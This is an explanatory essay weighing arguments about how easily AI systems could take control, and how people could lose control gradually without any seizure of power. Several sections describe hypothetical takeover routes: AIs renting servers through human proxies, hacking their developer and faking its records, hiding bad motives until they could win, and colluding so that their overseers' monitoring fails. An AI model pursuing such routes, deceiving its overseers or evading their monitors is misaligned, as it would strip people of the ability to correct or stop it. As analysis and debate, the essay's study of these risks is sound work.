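# How Easily an AI Could Take Control, and What That Means for Building AI That Stays Under Control

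## How far ahead an AI could get, and whether that would be enough to take control

An AI takeover is an event in which one or more AI systems seize power, by force or deception, and leave humans unable to take it back. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, trace the worry at least to 1951, when Alan Turing wrote of thinking machines that would outstrip human powers and take control. It has become more pressing now that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind aim to build systems that can plan and act across most kinds of work. Researchers who expect such systems still disagree about how likely a takeover is, partly because they tend to conflate two questions: how far ahead an AI could get, and whether that lead would be enough to take control.

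One question is how large the capability gap could get, meaning how far one AI system or developer is ahead of the others in test scores, in months or in what it can do. AI systems that do AI research could cause an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates rapidly, and a lead of a few months might then grow into an enormous gap. But the gap might stay small if rivals copy each other quickly. The other question is where the takeover threshold lies, which is the lowest capability, relative to the rest of the world's defences, at which a takeover attempt would probably succeed.

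The size of an AI's lead does not by itself determine how easily it could take control. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a very large lead in military technology. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) hosted an online discussion of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One participant thought a ruthless American government could have conquered the world by hitting Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities might only have sent it rolling across the rest of Europe. If the reply is right, taking over would have been hard despite the large lead. Someone could also consistently expect the leading AI developers to stay within weeks of one another and still think takeover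 would be easy, for example because the world's computer networks and laboratories are so badly defended that a system barely ahead of its rivals could manage it.

One rough estimate in the same discussion was that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about ten thousand times more productive to outcompete everyone else. A critic thought this threshold was too high, because the team could target a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth faster than others created it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that even a ten-thousandfold increase would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that after a thousandfold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, so a suddenly dominant firm was more likely to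 have its assets confiscated than to start plundering everyone else. He did allow that a large lead could open abruptly if there were a sudden change in which resources matter. For instance, if AI research capacity became most of what counts, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself with 90%. These are forum comments more than a decade old, and the figures are illustrative.

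### When AI power would mean human powerlessness

Human disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to steer their own future. A takeover is one way this could happen. Another is gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems replace people step by step in the economy, culture and government without anyone seizing power.

Suppose AI systems did acquire a great deal of power. Would humans lose theirs? The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that this needs more proof than it usually gets. He separates three things people might lose:

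- **Domination:** AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, in that they can make people do what they would not otherwise do. A good basketball coach has power over the team without dominating it, because the players consent and the coach uses the power for their benefit.
- **Incapacitation:** people can no longer build decent lives for themselves, with food, shelter and company.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its say in the decisions that shape civilisation.

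Humans can suffer one of these without the others. Bales imagines humans who keep control of most of the Earth and live well on it while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The humans are not incapacitated, but they have no say in nearly everything that happens.

Bales thinks that AI systems gaining power would not necessarily mean humans losing it, because the word "power" has two senses. Illegitimate power *over* someone comes at that person's expense, but power *to* get things done need not come at anyone's. For example, when a scientist cures cancer, both the scientist and the patients gain power of the second kind. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, computing and technology help with almost any goal, which researchers call instrumental convergence. This reason concerns power to get things done, so it doesn't by itself show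 that humans would lose power.

The argument therefore needs a further reason for an AI to want control over people, and Bales finds two candidates. The AI might want to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a competitor. For this its abilities would have to fall in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to control humans but not so strong that human labour is worthless to it and human resistance harmless. The AI would also have to gain more from force than from trade. War harms even the winner, and an AI that attacked humans would face retaliation from people using whatever AI systems they still controlled. In a multipolar world, where several AIs or developers are of comparable strength, humans could ally with some AIs against others.

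Alternatively, an AI might gather resources without limit and leave people too little to live on. It would not need to control anybody, so this risk does not depend on the Goldilocks zone. It depends on whether the AI has broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. A trading system that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, has such a goal, while a system that advises on a single trade within the next minute does not.

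Bales closes with ten claims relevant to this question. Four are about goals: some AI systems will be goal-driven, some of their goals will be broad, humans won't have enough control to make those goals compatible with human flourishing, and seeking power will help achieve them. Three are about ability: some goal-driven systems will be much more capable than humans at the relevant tasks, such systems will outnumber humans, and humans will voluntarily give them substantial power. The last three are about circumstances: the Goldilocks zone exists, force works better for an AI than peaceful cooperation, and AI systems will seek power in settings where their gain is a human loss.

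Radical disempowerment does not require all ten claims to be true, and it would not be guaranteed even if they were. Some of the claims matter to only one of the two routes, so it would be a mistake to multiply the ten probabilities and conclude that the risk is tiny. Bales considers the question unsettled. He grants that the case is fairly strong if one accepts the assumptions of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, who both envisage radically superhuman systems with unbounded ambitions. But he finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative and takes that as a reason for scepticism.

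### Decisive strategic advantage and the first critical try

Bostrom calls a large enough lead a *decisive strategic advantage*. Its holder is far enough ahead, in technology and in other ways, "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in a February 2025 essay). The holder could take complete control but might never try.

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but far from obvious, that if progress is extremely rapid, the first superintelligent agent, one vastly better than humans across the board, would have enough of an advantage to take control. Somewhat weaker AIs would already have changed the world by the time it arrived, and some of them, inside the same company, would have worked on hardening the company's security and testing its monitoring. Rival developers' systems would be improving quickly too. It is also unclear how much of an advantage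 superintelligence gives against large numbers of fast, easily copied AIs that are only somewhat better than humans.

Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* describes four ways the danger could arise, and a single dominant AI is only one of them.

| Form of advantage | The situation | What it needs to end in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | A single AI could take over without help from other AIs | That AI tries |
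| Coordinated | A group of AIs could take over together and is able to coordinate | All of them try, and they do coordinate |
| Uncoordinated, short period | Humans would lose power if a set of AIs each grabbed for it within a short time | All of them do so in that window, with no common plan needed |
| Uncoordinated, long period | The same, but the grabs for power could be spread over a longer time | All of them do so at some point in the longer window |

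Carlsmith thinks people should work to ensure that no single AI is ever able to take over, by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to each system. But this probably requires other AIs. Defending against a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent defender, and humans may need another AI to monitor one whose behaviour they cannot follow. Once people depend on these protective AIs, the protectors and the AIs they guard against might together be able to overpower humans. Ways to lessen this dependence include security tools that are not agents, technologies that favour the defender, and limits on the channels through which AIs could conspire.

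Closing those channels does not prevent uncoordinated power-seeking. One AI might escape from a laboratory and copy itself across servers in one country, and another might do the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. People have time to contain the first if the second escapes six months later, but they may not if it escapes within a few days. A war or natural disaster could prompt many AIs to seek power at once, and so could seeing another AI try to.

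On the other hand, scenarios in which many AIs take control require more explanation. Every AI needed for the takeover must have bad motives. If the AIs coordinate, each must find it worthwhile despite getting a smaller share, and there must be a reason for them to make a deal with each other rather than one that leaves some humans with real power.

Yudkowsky argues that developers have to get an AI's motives right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone, because nobody will be left to learn from a mistake. Carlsmith ties the phrase to the first moment when an AI, or a set of AIs, has one of the four advantages. An AI with bad motives that attempted a takeover before then would fail, but afterwards whether people survive depends on what the AI chooses to do.

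Developers can still learn something beforehand. They can study failures that fall short of catastrophe, and they might catch an AI in an unsuccessful attempt. People have also done hard things on the first try, such as landing on the moon, by practising under similar but less dangerous conditions. Whether that approach works here depends on whether weaker AIs, or the same AI under test, are similar enough to an AI with a real chance to take control. One reason for doubt, which did not apply to the moon landing, is that an AI with bad motives may try to hide them.

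The danger also probably won't begin at a single moment. Carlsmith notes that each new system may be only somewhat more likely than the last to succeed at a takeover. An AI that would succeed easily can ignore the consequences of failing, but one with poor odds has to weigh them, much as an employee would who wasn't sure of getting away with hacking the company's payment system. An AI below the takeover threshold could still attempt a takeover, especially if it expected little from behaving well.

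### Intent alignment and constraint

Jha and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "alignment": AI that reliably does its tasks, AI that avoids making social ills worse, and AI that does not pursue harmful ends such as a takeover. These aims can conflict. A model that no longer makes things up is more reliable, but if it has bad motives, it may also be better at scheming.

Intent alignment is narrower. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano defines it as the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". Because this depends on what the AI is trying to do, an AI that misunderstands a request and carries it out badly can still be intent-aligned. An AI that is quietly working towards something else is not intent-aligned, even if it performs flawlessly.

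An AI can follow instructions without sharing human values. If it is told to abandon a project, it does. An AI that acts on its own idea of what is good for humanity might carry on because it judged the project worth finishing, and if that idea were slightly wrong, people might have no way to correct it. The drawback of an AI that follows instructions is that it could serve a tyrant.

A constrained system is an AI whose builders deliberately limit its goals, permissions or reach so that people can correct or stop it. They might give it only tasks that end within a day, keep it off outside networks, and have another AI read its work. Carlsmith distinguishes shaping what an AI wants (motivation control) from shaping what it can do (option control). He complains that debate focuses on the extremes of an AI that could be trusted with any amount of power or safeguards that would hold however bad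 its motives were. Ordinary safety combines both kinds of control, as when societies prevent crime by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

Making a system safer can take time and money or reduce its performance. A developer with no competitors could accept these losses, but one whose rivals are weeks behind risks losing customers, investors and its lead to a company that skips safety tests. The first system to approach the takeover threshold may then be one with fewer constraints.

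### Useful but not yet able to take over

How tightly a developer must constrain an AI depends partly on the useful level, the capability the AI needs to do the work its builders want. If the useful level is below the takeover threshold, AIs in the range between them can do the work but could not take over even if they tried. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" of this kind, in which AIs are capable enough to transform safety research, risk evaluation and the world's ability to hold back dangerous development, but people's precautions still leave them unable to disempower humanity.

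Both ends of the range can move. The useful level varies with the task, and Carlsmith suggests that helping rivals to coordinate may take less capability than alignment research does. Better cybersecurity, monitoring for rogue AIs and faster vaccine development would raise the threshold for takeover, and AIs could do much of that work. The threshold also depends on everyone else's defences, so a system that could take over a world of much weaker AIs might fail in one where other AIs were nearly as capable.

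Carlsmith is not confident that developers will benefit from such a range, and he is even less confident that it would last, since AIs good enough to transform safety research could probably also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long associated with Yudkowsky, are more pessimistic. As Carlsmith understands their view, AI help with alignment will be useless, unsafe or some mix of the two until humans make radical progress themselves, probably after technology has enhanced their own minds. Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up on the most powerful tool available before seriously trying to use it. But trying takes time, and a developer can only get that time by holding back a stronger system while its competitors keep building theirs.

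## Arguments that a highly capable AI could take control, and the replies

How long developers can work with AIs that are useful but unable to take over depends on what it would take to overpower humanity. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs no cleverer than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. Bostrom, and more recently Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, argue that an AI much cleverer than people could do so from a small start. If Karnofsky is right, the takeover threshold may be close to the level at which AI can do most human jobs, which is the level companies are aiming for. The argument from superior intelligence allows for a much higher threshold.

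### Enough copies of an ordinary mind

Karnofsky leaves aside why AIs would want to take control. He supposes that humans "for some weird reason" keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow them, and asks whether the AIs would win, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes each AI has about the abilities of a skilled person working remotely from a computer.

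Training an AI takes far more computing than running it afterwards, so whoever has trained one can run a great many copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing a human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain. He assumes that training the first such system, around 2036, takes 10^30 operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power that went into training would then be enough for

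10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years,

of work by a single copy, or a year's work by 300 million copies. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, reserves included, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population.

The size of the population depends on the ratio between the computing power needed to train the AI and the computing power needed to run a copy, and nobody knew either figure. Cotra's central estimate for running a copy is ten times the figure assumed here, which on its own would cut the population to 30 million. But her central estimate for training is also higher, and Karnofsky notes that using her central assumptions throughout would make the population larger.

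One initially sceptical reader checked Karnofsky's idea against the language models of the time. A company that spends as much on running a model as it did on training it can generate about as much text as the model learned from, to within a factor of ten. For GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on a large part of the public web, that would be another internet's worth of text. The reader largely came to agree with Karnofsky, but expected the number of copies to level off once developers ran short of new text, because a larger model costs more to run as well as to train. The number of workers this amounts to depends on how much text, including its own reasoning, an AI has to write to do one person's job.

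Other readers objected that a company might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run copies of the AI. Karnofsky answered that investors willing to fund a speculative project of that size would surely pay as much again once it had worked.

The copies could then earn money, since each might have the skills of a well-paid scientist, programmer or trader. They could use it to rent more hardware, and their research could make each copy cheaper to run. Karnofsky thinks the population could quickly reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one. He expects companies to carry out most of this expansion themselves, because it would be profitable, and to put AIs in charge of robots and perhaps weapons as they do.

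Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that people would hand over important work so freely. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people will trust a system with important tasks only after it has worked reliably on minor ones. If someone told a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They also point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence.

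The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the pace of adoption depends on the most aggressive users. Hospitals may take years to adopt an official tool for predicting sepsis, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. It also thinks adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces matters much more than adoption by everyone else.

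The paperclip robot is a poor model for the AIs Karnofsky has in mind, because it misbehaves openly and so fails its early tests, whereas his AIs mostly behave well until they have a real chance of winning. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this possibility and regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can handle with testing, monitoring and help from other AIs. The disagreement about adoption therefore depends partly on whether developers can catch an AI that is pretending to behave well.

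### From money to physical force

People could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make taking control harder for the AIs, which would need at least one "headquarters" where they could run machines, do research and build equipment without interference. He suggests several ways to get one. The AIs could pay, deceive or threaten people into renting buildings and servers, so that on paper everything belonged to humans. They could break into the systems of the company that runs them and fake its records, so that the machines appeared to be doing the company's work. Or, if they already operated enough drones and other weapons, they could defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

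Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But many of the people AIs recruit in Karnofsky's scenario would be acting in what they took to be their own interests, because the AIs would be offering them money, valuable inventions or a good position under the new rulers. Ordinary criminals hire accomplices this way.

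Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid doomed attacks and then start fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together. One reader thought the comparison too gloomy, because many people stand to gain from either side's victory in a civil war, whereas almost everybody would lose from an AI takeover. The reader therefore expected people to find it easier to unite against the AIs, but admitted that humanity's record of cooperating on global problems is far from flawless. Another reader pointed out that slave revolts have historically failed, and that people who knew they were relying on a population that might revolt would take precautions. These are reasonable points against a slow or clumsy attempt, but they help less if, as Karnofsky imagines, the AIs can keep the scale of their operation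 ambiguous until it is strong enough to deter an attack. He notes that many fairly small countries have this kind of deterrent today.

The AIs could use a secure base to manufacture weapons in large numbers, hack into other people's equipment, or develop something new such as an engineered disease. After taking control, they would also have to keep their computers running, which requires electricity and spare parts that people currently provide. One critic estimated that even a minimal economy, with enough power stations, lorries and workshops to keep the computers running and build more robots, would take many thousands of human-shaped robots, and that a million would probably suffice. Existing robots were nowhere near capable enough. The reply was that the AIs wouldn't need to replace the whole economy at once, because they could use existing chips and machinery for decades before making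 their own.

AIs' dependence on human industry is a strong reason to doubt that an AI could soon kill everyone and keep operating. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AIs could take control, because they might leave people alive and force them to keep the power stations running. The argument also weakens as people build more robot factories.

Karnofsky thinks keeping the number of AIs small wouldn't remove the danger either. If governments and companies deliberately gave human-level AI only a tiny share of the world's computers, the rest would be available to any AI that escaped, a situation he describes with the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then find human allies to rent more, and the operation might look like an ordinary finance firm from outside. But the escape would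 have to go unnoticed for quite a while, and governments and companies that had chosen to ration AI would presumably be watching who rented large numbers of computers.

### An AI much cleverer than people

Many people who worry about takeover don't expect AI to stay at human level for long, since it could help improve itself. Bostrom describes a system with "cognitive superpowers" that could do its own AI research, hack into software across the world, manipulate people, make a fortune, and design weapons that are cheap and quick to build but strong enough to beat an army. It would also plan better than humans and could avoid any takeover attempt they were likely to detect and stop.

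In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can predict who would win a conflict with a highly capable AI without knowing how it would win. Someone who plays a top chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. The book includes a story about Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its developer, but only as an example of how things might happen, so finding a flaw in one scenario does little to refute the argument. However, chess players start with equal pieces, and even a superb player loses after giving up enough of them. An AI that began with a few stolen servers would face opponents who own nearly everything else.

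Narayanan and Kapoor make a more general version of this point. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, which they distinguish from capability. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that this need not give AI systems dangerous amounts of power, because people can decide what those systems have access to. They also see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. When a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest.

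The AI Futures Project answers the complaint about "intelligence" with a 2017 joke paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Whether a long thin snake is bigger than a person depends on how you measure, but a jumbo jet is bigger than either. Similarly, it can be unclear which of two geniuses is cleverer, even though both are obviously cleverer than a tree shrew.

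This addresses the worry about definitions but not the point about access to resources. The comparison between AI and people with AI also has a gap, because it assumes that the AI helping people is on their side. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. If the same became true of other work and the machine had bad motives, the partnership would not protect people.

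They predict that few real tasks are like chess. In many areas, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled humans are already close to that limit. Their examples are forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They criticise one test of AI persuasion because some of its tasks required people to give up nothing and others very little, such as donating a £20 bonus to charity. Success on the test was therefore weak evidence of whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

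The AI Futures Project agrees that there are limits but sees no reason to put them at human level. It says a sensible observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock found a small group of "superforecasters" who did better, and later teams with statistical tools did better again. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may not be much room left to improve. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about both skills, that wouldn't settle how hard takeover is, because an AI could still far surpass people at hacking or weapons research.

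### Experiments and specialists

Another objection is that intelligence can't replace observation. A computational physicist who has written a series of sceptical posts about AI takeover discusses Yudkowsky's suggestion that a superintelligence could work out general relativity from a few webcam frames of a falling apple. The physicist thinks this is impossible because the footage doesn't contain evidence that all masses attract each other, and more data of the wrong kind wouldn't help.

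An AI also can't always calculate what it hasn't observed. Solving the basic equation of quantum mechanics exactly, even for a few atoms, could take more memory than there are atoms in the universe. Scientists use approximations instead and run experiments to find out whether they are good enough. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI gets someone to mix proteins in a beaker, which produces a microscopic factory. The physicist doubts that any AI could model the proteins accurately enough to succeed without a lot of trial and error, which would take time, might fail, and would give people a chance to notice.

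The AI Futures Project offers a partial reply in its discussion of how fast AI can learn real-world jobs. Self-driving cars took two decades to learn what a teenager learns in a few months, which the group thinks suggests that current AI uses data poorly and that future AI might do much better. Such an AI would need fewer experiments, but it would still lack observations that nobody has made. The physicist's objection therefore seems strong against takeover plans that need radically new technology to work the first time. But Karnofsky's AIs could rely on hacking, money and familiar kinds of weapons, and they would have people and laboratories to run any experiments they still needed.

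The physicist also expects AIs to specialise. The winner of an Olympic triathlon is not the world's best swimmer, cyclist or runner, and would lose a relay to a team of those three. When the physicist wrote, ChatGPT was terrible at chess compared with a dedicated chess program. If that pattern lasts, the best AI for a complex job may be a manager directing many specialists. The manager need not be especially clever, and people could replace it if it caused trouble. Such an AI might also be bad at world conquest because nobody had trained it for that, just as Bobby Fischer's brilliance at chess did not stop him from believing wild conspiracy theories.

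But companies will train AIs in many of the skills needed to take control. One commenter pointed out that running a multinational corporation takes strategic planning, computer security, engineering and skill at getting people to do things. OpenAI's general-purpose models also improved at nearly everything at once between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A defender of the specialisation argument accepted that such a model might eventually beat every human, but said it would still have to beat all the other AIs, including specialists that had improved just as quickly. On this view, takeover becomes likely only if capability is concentrated in a few hands, for instance because one system improves itself very fast.

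The triathlon comparison also overlooks that a manager with a team of specialists is about as capable as the team. A manager with bad motives would therefore be dangerous even if it couldn't play chess itself. How dangerous depends largely on whether people could actually replace it, and whether the specialists would keep taking its orders in the meantime.

### Other AIs as defenders

If taking control depends on an AI's strength relative to everyone else's, other AIs could keep the takeover threshold too high for it to reach. Narayanan and Kapoor think that giving defenders powerful AI often gives them the advantage, because they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before an attack. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to find bugs in open-source software. People guarding against a deceptive AI can also examine its internal workings, which they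 can't do with a human enemy, and limit each system's access to what its task requires.

The AI Futures Project agrees that such measures matter while AIs are near human level, and thinks they could give people valuable time. It doubts that they would work against a much smarter AI. Good passwords will stop an ordinary criminal but not a determined national intelligence service. Intelligence agencies never rely on computer security alone, and also try to make sure their own staff aren't working for the enemy. The group concludes that it is better not to have a much smarter AI as an adversary in the first place.

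The physicist is more hopeful, and imagines every rogue AI facing a thousand equally powerful safe AIs. Making AIs more powerful then wouldn't bring them closer to taking over, because the defenders would improve too. If a rogue AI waited for a better moment, newer systems that people built in the meantime might overtake it. Some AIs might therefore attempt a takeover too early and fail, and each failure would lead to tighter security and more safety research.

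A critic answered that if one AI doesn't destroy the world, somebody will build a more capable one. The physicist replied that earlier events affect the outcome. If a failed attempt killed ten million people, the next AI would face a very different world, and the difficulty of takeover might grow faster than AIs' capabilities. Another commenter doubted that we would learn much from early attempts, arguing that if an AI rushes because it expects stronger hostile AIs soon, the situation is bad whatever it does, and if it rushes because it expects stronger friendly AIs, the world was probably going to be fine. This argument overlooks how people might respond to the attempt, although they would have to respond quickly.

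The defenders might also side with the attackers, as Carlsmith warned. Karnofsky thinks a balance of power among companies and governments would not help in that case. He would instead compare the number of AIs and what they control with what humans have.

### Could AIs trust one another enough to conspire?

One reader pressed Karnofsky on how AIs that were willing to conspire would manage to do it. An AI that proposes a coup to another AI takes a risk, because the other might be loyal to humans or might be a person posing as an AI. Karnofsky had suggested that AIs could open email accounts and write to each other. The reader asked whether a human could then pretend to be an AI and ask about the plans, and whether the people overseeing the AIs would also be reading the emails.

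AIs might seem better able than humans to conspire because they are software. One AI could perhaps read another's code and confirm what it would do, or the two could alter themselves to pursue a compromise between their goals. The reader objected that these methods would also help the overseers. A company can examine the AIs it runs, but its AIs normally can't see inside another company's. So a technique that let AIs verify each other's intentions should also let people find the AIs with bad intentions. Without such a technique, the overseers couldn't identify those AIs, but the conspirators couldn't check each other either. A successful plot seems to need AIs that can verify each other's intentions when their owners can't, and the reader thought that takeover stories often assume this without explaining it.

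Karnofsky replied that the objection assumed there would be powerful alignment techniques, and that experts disagree about whether there will be any. The reader denied assuming this and claimed only that the two problems are connected, so that if AIs find it easy to trust each other, people will probably find it easier to check them.

The reader seems to be right on that narrow point, but the connection could be weak. The hardest case for the reader is a population of copies. A copy may be able to learn another copy's goals by consulting its own, without inspecting the other's code. People can question the same model, but they need it to answer honestly. Even so, a copy would need to know that it was talking to another copy and not taking part in a test, and the developer controls most of what it sees. Copies also share weaknesses, so if people caught one in a plot, they would have reason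 to suspect them all.

The overseers' tools could also fail. The reader expected companies to use AIs to watch their AIs, and thought this would work well. But if the watchers were copies of the same model, or had similar motives, the AIs involved in a plot would control the best tools for detecting it. Another commenter worried that an AI might become too advanced for the tools used to examine it, and someone asked in reply why people wouldn't use AI to improve the tools. The tools also help only if companies use them, and one commenter expected most operators to put short-term advantage first, as firms in other industries do.

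AIs with different goals might also form a coalition because each expects to gain from it, as people do. Karnofsky thinks this is reasonably likely if developers train them all in similar ways, since they might then have more in common with each other than with humans. But two AIs that each want as much as possible of something could come into conflict over a very small difference in their goals. They would also compete for the same human allies. Humans could still lose control to several AIs that had never trusted each other, as Carlsmith shows with examples of AIs grabbing power separately.

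The objection from trust therefore looks much stronger against a plot that spans several companies, each with its own kind of AI and independent checks, than against a plot among hundreds of millions of copies of one model inside a single company. Karnofsky's arithmetic describes the second case.

### Which premises carry the weight

These exchanges make it hard to argue that a takeover is impossible. Karnofsky's route requires neither unknown physics nor a superhuman mind, and most replies are that some step would be slow, expensive or likely to be noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. The AI Futures Project objects that being unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were safe.

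Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on his starting assumption that the AIs want to take over. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, agrees with Bales that instrumental convergence is not enough to justify this assumption. Agents that would find power useful may not pursue it, and those that do may stop well short of leaving humanity permanently without control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He accepts that training can give an AI the wrong goals. One system that was supposed to open chests with keys learned to collect the keys and ignore the chests. But he thinks such examples come mostly from very simple systems and are far from enough to support the argument. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether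 it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understands what people object to, but weaker evidence about what a more capable model would do with real power, because an AI that wanted to deceive people could give the same answer.

If we assume that an AI has a motive to take control, most of the remaining disagreement is about how many AIs act together, whether people notice in time, and who controls the machines and the other AIs. Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that each step from an initial failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence. For example, evidence that an AI can break into servers doesn't show that it could keep control of them once people started looking.

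We can't determine where the takeover threshold lies by argument alone. Sienicki and Sienicki write the problem as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), between what AI systems can do at a given time and people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They add that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that the gap could widen while the existing safeguards were still good enough. The physicist's optimistic story has the same limitation, because its figure of one AI in a billion being capable of world domination is assumed rather than measured. Someone could accept every step of Karnofsky's argument and still not know whether taking control would require a hundred thousand copies or a billion.

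## Arguments that people could lose control without any seizure of power

The takeover threshold matters only if some AI tries to take over. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control even if no AI ever tries to take it. They argue that companies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people, and that this need will fade as AI replaces people in one role after another.

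### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence institutions by being necessary, since no economy or state has ever run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence matters more and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

People do most of the work and buying in the economy. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies grow and ship coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because they have jobs. If AI did those jobs more cheaply, most of that income would stop. People would then lose much of their influence over what companies make, unless somebody gave them money another way.

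Culture depends on people too. A belief that ruined its followers has usually died out with them, but AI systems that write, recommend content and talk to one another could keep such a belief going. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate, and even a dictator needs people to staff the security services.

AI could remove these needs without anyone intending it. A firm whose AI has to wait for human approval will be slower than a rival whose AI doesn't, and a government may automate its army because another government has. One part of society might correct another, as when voters make the state regulate companies, but companies also influence voters and states. For decades, tobacco firms used their money to sway public policy and attitudes, and firms that profit from automation could do the same.

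### A state that no longer needs its workers

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue by taxing people's wages and spending, and 20% by taxing company profits. A general strike would threaten most of its budget, so it has good reason to keep workers educated, healthy and reasonably content. Companies then automate, and thirty years later the proportions have reversed. The government taxes the automated firms and pays every citizen a comfortable income, and elections go on as before.

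Suppose voters want to stop data centres from spreading over farmland. If the government agrees, it loses revenue, and the firms may move to a country with looser rules. If it refuses, a strike will barely affect its budget. Protesters face a largely automated police force, and AI has replaced many of the officials who might have refused to act against them. The firms can also fund persuasive campaigns for the data centres. The voters might still win, but they have to rely on the law and politicians' goodwill, because they can no longer withhold much that the government needs.

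Kulveit and colleagues compare this to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and so have less need to attend to their citizens. The state payments in the example replace lost wages, but they leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them. The comparison is suggestive but not close. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, while even the harshest oil state needs human soldiers.

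The people in this example stay comfortable while their share of influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative* disempowerment. In the *absolute* form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

### Why the AIs don't need to disobey

AIs below the takeover threshold could cause this loss of control, because they wouldn't have to overpower anyone. They would only need to be good and cheap enough for employers to prefer them for most kinds of work, which is roughly the useful level that companies are aiming for.

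People could lose control even if the AIs were intent-aligned, meaning that they did what their operators asked. The tax office's AI would collect taxes, the company's AI would raise profits and the lobbyist's AI would write good briefings. The problem is what institutions have reason to ask for once they no longer need people. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions is not enough. They suggest limits on what AIs may own or decide, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. But they expect the limits to be mostly a stopgap, since companies will try harder to get round rules that cost them more, and countries without such rules may become the strongest. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks the danger would remain even if people survived the more sudden threats from AI, and he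 knows of no good solution.

### Could competition among aligned AIs end in disaster?

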